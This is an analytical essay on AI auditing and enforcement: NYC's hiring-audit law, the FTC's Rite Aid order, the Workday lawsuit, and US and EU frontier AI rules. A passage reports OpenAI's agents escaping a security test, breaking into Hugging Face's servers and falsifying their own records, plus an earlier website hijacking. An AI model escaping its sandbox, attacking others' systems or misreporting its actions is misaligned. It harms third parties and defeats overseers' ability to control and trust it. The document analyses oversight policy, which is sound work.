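Publishing scope statements is the easiest remedy and could start immediately. METR and Redwood Research included one in their report on OpenAI's agents. But these statements only help people who read them, and a customer may see only the word "audited".

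### The case against stricter rules

There may not be enough auditors to choose from. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, many of them at government institutes. Some organisations specialise in assessing deception by AI models and others in assessing biological risks, so assigning auditors purely at random could put the wrong experts on an audit. Many qualified people also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings.

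Requiring audits before there are enough auditors could lead to many poor audits. Small companies might also drop products they could not afford to have audited. In Gujarat the new fee was almost twice the old average. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost a total of $1,300 per plant and brought a benefit of $7,300, but no comparable estimate exists for AI. The large developers could easily afford even a multimillion-dollar audit, so cost is a better argument for exempting small companies than for letting large ones choose their auditors.

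The most serious objection to assigning auditors is the loss of trust. An auditor can measure a factory's emissions without its goodwill, but an AI auditor needs the company's staff to explain systems that outsiders barely understand. Staff may tell an assigned stranger only what the rules require. Companies also have good reason to worry about an auditor who works for a competitor or handles secrets carelessly. A rule could let a company reject an auditor for a documented conflict of interest or security problem without letting it choose the replacement.

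## From a broken rule to a penalty

After an auditor reports a breach, a regulator or court still has to prove it, order a remedy and impose a penalty. The European Commission did all of this when it fined X, but authorities never learn of many breaches.

Penalties also affect companies that never receive one, because they can make it cheaper to obey than to take the risk. A company that cares only about money will comply when:

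p × F > C

Here p is the chance that an authority catches and penalises the company, F is the penalty, and C is the cost of complying. If compliance costs $20,000 and the penalty is $500,000, p must be above 4%. An authority that detects half of all breaches, proves half of those and penalises half of the proven ones penalises only one offender in eight.

The condition does not account for companies that obey on principle or those that break a rule because they misunderstood it. It also assumes that a larger penalty can fully make up for a lower chance of being penalised. In practice, a small company cannot pay more than it owns, and officials may hesitate to impose a fine that seems out of proportion to the offence.

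### What Local Law 144 demands

New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies to screen candidates with such a tool unless they meet three conditions:

- An independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year.
- The employer has published a summary of the results on its website.
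- The employer has told candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and has said which qualifications and characteristics it assesses.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The audit does not cover age or disability. The auditor must have no involvement with the tool and no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer hires the auditor, so these are second-party audits by the contract test. The city does not approve auditors in advance.

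Local Law 144 does not require an employer to take any specific action after an audit, even if the result is bad, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply. Other laws against discrimination would apply, but the department passes complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

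Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's worked example, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. They were 17 of 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit them. The exemption has a statistical reason, since selecting one more of the 17 would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But it also means the smallest groups can go unprotected every year.

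### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rule, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40% and two other criteria 30% each needs an audit, while one that gives the score 30% and an interview 40% does not. Applicants cannot see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, without registering that decision anywhere.

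An employer that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year of daily violations would cost between about $182,000 and $546,500, and the city can add fines for missing notices. The city can also ask a court to order compliance, but the employer could comply by carrying out the audit without making the tool fairer.

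### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

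It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of employers broke the law, but nobody knows how many used a covered tool. If only 18 did, every one of them had published an audit. If 200 did, only 9% had. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider cannot tell whether a missing document is a breach. An employer without a visible audit may:

- use no automated tool, or use one that it considers outside the law;
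- not know about the law;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have paid for an audit and decided not to publish it;
- have published the audit where few people would find it.

The researchers also asked employers directly. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The law changed that company's behaviour, but human reviewers may not have treated its applicants any more fairly.

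Some employers appear to have hidden poor results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. In a companion study, however, people in the audit industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit but declined to post it. One employer had withdrawn a report with low ratios before the students began their search.

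Employers have a reason to hide a ratio below 0.8, because publishing it can help a rejected applicant or a federal agency build a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's fine. Still, the evidence of hiding is indirect. The sample was mostly employers that recruit Cornell students, and the search took place only about four months after enforcement began.

### What 116 published audits revealed

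Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for much longer and by November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one of these audits.

Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with at least one low ratio, whereas the earlier study by Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios and found that 2.3% were low. A full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If 2.3% of ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one. The different ways of counting could therefore explain much of the gap between the studies.

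A low ratio is only a reason to investigate, especially when a group is small. The larger problem was missing information. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that every applicant with missing data belonged to one group. If x applicants have missing data, that group's true selection rate lies between:

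selected / (applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Suppose a tool selects 45 of the 100 applicants known to be Black and 50% of the group with the highest selection rate, for an impact ratio of 0.90. If the race of another 50 applicants is unknown and all of them are Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 30% to 63%, depending on how many of those 50 were selected, and the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27.

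By this method, 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share would fall to 28%. These percentages don't estimate how many tools discriminate, but they show that a reassuring ratio can depend on people the auditor left out.

The choice of data created further problems. An employer using a tool for the first time may rely on an audit of other employers' applicants. Later it can use a shared audit if it contributes its own data, but readers often cannot tell how much of the data came from that employer. Auditors can use invented test data if there are too few real applicants, and 16% of reports relied on it. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, so its audit could not measure how the tool treats real people.

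For tools that score applicants, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart. About 55% of one group and 45% of the other will score above the median, an impact ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of all applicants, it will select about 12.2% of the first group and 7.8% of the second, a ratio of 0.64. The published audit would then show a ratio above the four-fifths threshold even though the ratio for actual selections is well below it.

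Two of the paper's six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stronger rules on hiring tools. The team published its data and code, so sceptics can check the counts. Its recommendations include a public register of audits and a requirement to file an audit before using a tool. A register would make missing audits easier to find, but employers could still decide they had nothing to file unless the city defined more clearly which tools are covered.

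### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had examined 32 companies with published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

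The 17 problems were potential breaches, and one company could have more than one. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies published the results. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. All 32 companies in the review had published something, so it missed employers that had hidden an audit or never commissioned one.

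The department relied mainly on complaints to find breaches, but its complaint system worked badly. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report a problem with a hiring tool, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

Even a working helpline would miss many breaches. The department asks people for the name and type of the tool and a description of any notice they received. An applicant whose employer gave no notice will probably not know that a tool was used, let alone its name, so a small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying.

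The department also lacked money and expertise. Its head at the time told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She promised an "education-first approach".

In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints, monitor the yearly deadline and consult the city's technology office, but it declined to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had reported.

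Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller later concluded that the law did allow proactive enforcement, but that the department rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the department could have looked for breaches without a new law.

### Would a rational employer comply?

No reliable public figure exists for the price of an audit, so this estimate assumes $20,000. The maximum fine for a full year of daily violations is $546,500, so an audit costs less than the expected fine if the chance of a penalty is above 3.7%. At the lower figure of about $182,000, the threshold is 11%. The fines are therefore large enough to deter an employer that expects even modest enforcement.

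The Comptroller's review gives a rough idea of how likely the department was to notice a breach. Suppose all 17 potential problems were real, and the one the department found was among them. It then noticed one breach in 17, or about 6%. The table assumes that the department fines every employer whose breach it notices:

| Employers reviewed each year | Fine for each detected breach | Average penalty per offender |
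|---|---|---|
| All | $546,500 | $32,100 |
| One in ten | $546,500 | $3,200 |
| One in ten | $182,000 | $1,070 |
| One in ten | $500, as a single first violation | $3 |

A $20,000 audit is worthwhile only in the first case, which requires the department to review every employer. Reviewing even one in ten would be a large increase, since the department examined only 32 companies in the period the Comptroller studied. The assumption that every detected breach leads to a fine is also optimistic. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in June 2025.

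The calculation counts an error in a published audit the same as a missing audit, although one may be easier to detect than the other. It also leaves out bad publicity, which would give employers more reason to comply. But it suggests that better detection would help more than higher fines. If the department reviewed one employer in ten and noticed half of the breaches, the average penalty at the maximum fine would rise from $3,200 to $27,300, with no change to the law.

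An employer with a poor result has less reason to comply. In 2023 iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older applicants. If publishing a low impact ratio made a similar settlement ten percentage points more likely, the expected cost of compliance would rise by $36,500. Publishing would then be cheaper only if the employer faced at least a 10% chance of the maximum fine for not publishing.

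This makes the law weakest where an audit would be most useful. A safe harbour, under which a published audit could not be used against the employer in court, would reduce the incentive to hide bad results, but it could deprive rejected applicants of evidence. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum acceptable impact ratio, which would oblige employers to act on bad results. Without better detection, though, that obligation would give employers another reason to hide them.

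### A more aggressive city agency

Sam Levine took over the department around the start of 2026, after the Comptroller's review, and has more money and staff and a new research division for investigations that rely on data. The law firm WilmerHale's warning to clients, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities and advises companies to review their automated hiring tools.

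Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The city has also ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees, under the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026). It is unclear whether the department has yet fined anyone under Local Law 144. An investigation of employers that have published nothing would be an important sign of change, since the old approach was least likely to catch them.

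Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Unlike New York City's audit requirement, the prohibition addresses the harm itself. But enforcing it requires someone to prove discrimination, which is much harder than proving that an audit is missing.

### The ban on Rite Aid's face recognition

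Levine previously ran the consumer protection bureau of the FTC, the federal agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In December 2023, while he was there, the FTC announced an order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. The software produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, searched them or told them to leave, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl.

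The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had allowed poor-quality photos into its database, and had not tracked how often the matches were wrong. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores.

The order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the photos it had collected and any algorithms built from them. If it later used another automated system to identify customers by their bodies or voices, it had to test the system for accuracy and bias, and shut the system down if the company could not control the risks.

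These remedies are much stronger than those in Local Law 144. The FTC did not need a law requiring audits, because it could treat careless use of the technology as an unfair practice. It can also demand internal documents before it sues, so Rite Aid could not avoid scrutiny by deciding that an AI law did not cover its software. The order included no fine, but a company that breaks an FTC order can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

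However, the ban came more than three years after Reuters exposed the programme in July 2020. Rite Aid said it had already switched the cameras off by the time of the Reuters report, so publicity probably did more than the order to stop this harm. Rite Aid has since gone out of business, and the order now matters mainly as a warning to other retailers. How seriously they take it depends on whether they expect the FTC to bring similar cases, which is hard to predict because the agency chooses its targets and its priorities change with its leadership.

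### Evidence through a lawsuit

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring pages that used Workday's software. He received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers, not its software, make the hiring decisions.

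In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to continue. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated candidate screening to it. Local Law 144, by contrast, places its duties on the employer even when a vendor built the tool and holds most of the evidence.

In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for Mobley to pursue his age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Those applicants have to opt in, and Workday can later ask the court to break up the group. The group could be very large, because Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, although many people would have applied more than once.

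Mass claims can strengthen deterrence. If 100,000 people each won $1,000, a vendor would owe $100 million. Even a 1% chance of that outcome would justify spending up to $1 million on prevention. But the claimants would first have to prove their case, and a court could find that the software did not discriminate.

During the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents, data and sworn testimony from the other, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. In July 2025 Judge Lin ruled that the group could include applicants screened with HiredScore, a set of AI features that Workday had acquired. She ordered Workday to supply a list of the customers that had turned on those features.

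The students in New York had no way to get such a list. When they found no audit on an employer's website, they could not tell whether the employer used a tool at all. Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to get that information from the vendor, and the audits it requires would not have tested Mobley's age claim. Plaintiffs can also use discovery to get the data and internal records that show how a tool treated real applicants.

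This access has limits too. The judge can reject requests that are too broad or expensive, and courts often keep trade secrets and personal data confidential, so the public may never see the best evidence. Mobley knew whose software he was using because its name was on the application pages, but an applicant who never learns that a tool was involved is unlikely to sue its maker.

The case is still unresolved. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, October 2026) described it as a test of whether AI vendors can face discrimination claims under state law. It also reported that a federal memo in June had argued that enforcing disparate impact rules conflicts with the main federal law on job discrimination. These rules cover practices that harm one group more than another, even without intent. If federal agencies bring fewer such cases, states and private plaintiffs will have to do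 more to find and prove discrimination.

The plaintiffs in another suit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, argue that an AI score for a job applicant can count as a consumer report, like a credit report. Federal law generally gives people the right to see such reports and dispute errors in them. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could demand some of this information without first proving discrimination or filing a lawsuit.

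## Audit duties for developers of the most capable models

New York City's hiring law covers thousands of employers, most of which did not build the software they use. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the harms lawmakers fear most from them, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control, have not yet happened on a large scale. Because regulators cannot rely on victims' complaints to prevent these harms, the laws for these companies depend on what developers write down, test and report in advance.

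The main rules in the European Union and the United States are four laws and one voluntary agreement:

| Regime | Who audits | What they may see | Who reads the full report | What a developer must report | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforced since August 2026) | The EU's AI Office or its experts; outside evaluators under the Code of Practice | Documents, the model, source code | The AI Office | Serious incidents | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
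| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | No audit required | – | – | Four kinds of critical safety incident, within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No audit required | – | – | Similar incidents, within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | An auditor the developer hires every year | All "reasonably necessary" materials | The developer and the auditor; the state gets a redacted copy | The same incidents as in California, within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
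| White House accord (September 2026) | An auditor each company hires | Not specified | Not specified | Nothing | No penalty |

All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and their heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's strictest duties start at a tenth of that computation and do not depend on revenue.

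### The EU's AI Office

The AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

These duties have applied since August 2025 to models released from then on, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The Office can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market.

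The Office can evaluate a model only if it finds that the company's documents do not settle whether the company is complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. Since these evaluations are not yearly, a model could stay on the market for years without an official examination.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show it another way. Signatories agree to give the AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models by the time of release, and to have independent outsiders evaluate the model. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Few people do this work, so companies may be able to use the second exception.

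The Code also requires signatories to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and a death within ten.

The AI Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). ChatGPT is one such product. The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The National Law Review reported that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The EU can therefore now investigate the company behind a frontier model, but the AI Act's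 protections for job applicants will not apply until December 2027.

### Disclosure without audits in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how much outsiders were involved in them. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law forbids materially false statements about these risks and protects safety staff who report dangers.

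The framework is binding, but the company writes it and can weaken it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points.

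The law also gives the state no regular way to check whether a company follows its framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the approach as a first step. It recommends that governments gather evidence first, because AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to harm. It still calls for stronger outside evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports.

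California twice came close to requiring audits. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A 2025 draft of SB 53 also included them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law did not. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's legislators also dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act.

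The final RAISE Act copies much of SB 53 but gives developers less time to report incidents. They have 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe an incident has occurred, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write new rules, including further reporting requirements. Fees on developers will fund the office, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The office's power to write rules may prove more important than the shorter deadline, because it could respond to a new kind of incident without waiting for the legislature.

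### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into another company's servers. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53. They cite Mission Local, which reported that a state emergency official, Jonathan Snow, told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

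The explanation lies in the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

| Kind of incident | Did the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No. Nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No. The law sets the level at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
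| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | Only in part. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

The last part requires no injury, but it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion probably does not cover OpenAI's test, although KQED reported that it expressly does. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive the company, and the outside investigators later found that some agents had falsified their own records.

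OpenAI could still have argued that the deception did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The investigators had not yet published their findings when Snow spoke. His office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That general principle is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why deception by escaped agents should fall below the threshold.

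The developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies, much as New York City's employers decide whether they need a hiring audit. If the state receives no report, it can't easily tell whether nothing happened, the incident was too small to report, or the company broke the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

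A mandatory report would have added little in this case, because OpenAI could have filed a short, confidential statement up to 15 days after discovering the incident, and it went public sooner than that. The duty matters more when a company would prefer to stay silent. Mission Local cites a Reuters report of a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that incident either.

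OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to watch for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The new kind of incident is the more important part of this request. Incident reports under SB 53 already cover whether an incident involved internal use of a model, so the central obstacle was not that OpenAI's main model was unreleased. The proposed definition would cover the theft of Hugging Face's private code but not agents that attacked only OpenAI's own systems, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of those systems.

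State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and a yearly audit might not have caught agents that escaped between visits. But an auditor could have asked beforehand whether OpenAI monitored its research tests as closely as its internal coding work.

New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in largely the same way, so a shorter deadline would not have made the break-in reportable there. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the hack. Even without a reportable incident, he could seek penalties under SB 53 if OpenAI did not follow its own framework or made misleading statements about it.

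### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. From January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant expertise, and the lead auditor must sign the findings.

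These are second-party audits under the contract test, because the developer picks and pays the auditor. The ban on fees tied to results removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but the developer can still replace the auditor the following year.

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. That gives the auditor strong outside-the-box access. The Act does not mention querying the model, testing it without its safeguards or inspecting its weights, so an auditor who wants to do these things must argue that they are necessary. The developer can also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.

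The required audit covers only the developer's internal controls and whether it met the Act's requirements for its framework, risk assessments and public statements. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it carefully. The audit need not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section of the Act, although the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

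Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

The Act gives the state no explicit right to see the unredacted report, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). But it exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected the state to obtain some. The attorney general could probably demand one in a lawsuit, but the evidence needed to justify suing might be in the redacted part. A draft of California's SB 1047 avoided this problem by giving the attorney general the unredacted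 report on request, according to the California Legislature.

The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is 0.01% of a year's revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. An audit at the level Brundage and colleagues recommend for leading companies costs at least $1 million, so a company that cared only about money could skip its first audit without losing any.

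A second missed audit could cost a developer up to $3 million, and missed audits are easy to spot because developers must publish the report and the state keeps a list of the companies covered. Developers are therefore unlikely to refuse an audit outright. The greater danger is a cheap, shallow audit, because the Act sets no minimum budget or length and refers only to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which are still being developed for frontier AI.

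### The promise to the White House

The federal government has no comparable law. On September 29, 2026 several companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on dates for carrying them out, which Stan lists:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
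- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The companies are due to have auditors a year before Illinois requires them, which could give the new profession useful practice. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The published dates also leave unclear what the auditors may see and whether anyone outside the company will read the results.

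A company faces no penalty for breaking its promise. Publicity may put some pressure on companies, particularly while they want the White House's goodwill. It puts less pressure on them to ensure that an audit is good, because outsiders can count the companies that hired auditors but may be unable to judge the auditors' work.

### Competing plans for a federal law

Several proposals would replace or add to these promises. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, 2026, is before the House of Representatives. Its full title includes the words "Independent Evaluation", and Goyal and colleagues cite it as an example of federal legislation that would require audits of frontier companies.

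Two legislators, one from each party, have also released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper, the federal government would license and oversee independent verification organisations, and large frontier developers would hire one of them for their audits. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Licensing would give the government a way to remove bad auditors, which Illinois lacks, but developers would still choose among the licensed firms.

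Anthropic circulated its own AI safety bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

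Requiring a court case before the government can block a model protects companies from officials who act on weak evidence or for political reasons. But catastrophic risks from AI are inherently uncertain, and the government may be unable to prove that one is imminent until it is too late to prevent it. The government would also need good access to gather such proof.

In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside companies, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

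In most audit schemes, a company may have moved on to a new model before the auditor finishes. The 60-day waiting period could address this weakness. It is about twice as long as the four weeks (20 business days) that the EU's Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. But the delay would help only if auditors could use the time and someone had the power to extend it after a bad result.

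### Evaluators inside companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for long periods, with access close to that of its staff. METR already has researchers at Anthropic on these terms, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on embedded evaluation. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training, talk to the people building it, and notice problems that a formal request for documents would not reveal.

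Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. In their experiments, fairness audits needed much less access than detecting falsified answers, which gives some support to having both groups. The outside auditors could do the fairness audits much more cheaply.

The main risk is that evaluators who spend months alongside a company's staff will come to share their assumptions. A company that invited evaluators can also ask them to leave. A law could reduce that problem by giving them a right to stay and to report to a regulator. It would also have to settle what they could publish. Reuters reported in October that this question was already causing a fight behind the industry's calls for independent reviews.

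### An investigator for AI accidents

Some critics of the Hugging Face investigation want a public body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The Board can investigate a crash without the airline's invitation or consent, subpoena evidence and publish its conclusions. It cannot fine anyone or order a change, but the US Department of Transportation must respond to its recommendations.

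For AI, the greatest advantage of a public investigator would be its broader scope. OpenAI's outside investigators agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or its response to warnings, which a public investigator could have made its main subjects. Separating investigation from punishment would also help, since people may speak more freely to someone looking for causes than to someone preparing a case against them. American law keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages for a similar reason.

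An AI equivalent of the Board would depend on a duty to report, because an AI incident, unlike a plane crash, may leave no trace outside the company. Under SB 53's definition, it would not have heard about the Hugging Face break-in from the state. The Board also relies on aircraft makers for technical help, and an AI investigator would need the developer's staff even more. An investigator starts work after something has gone wrong, so it could complement regular audits but not replace them.

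### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The federal government can already compel companies to provide some of this evidence. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported, and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

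These powers go further than those in any American frontier AI law. The FTC can ask what executives knew and when, which OpenAI's outside investigators could not do. It also does not have to show that an incident killed or injured someone. Mission Local reported that members of Congress, by contrast, had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail".

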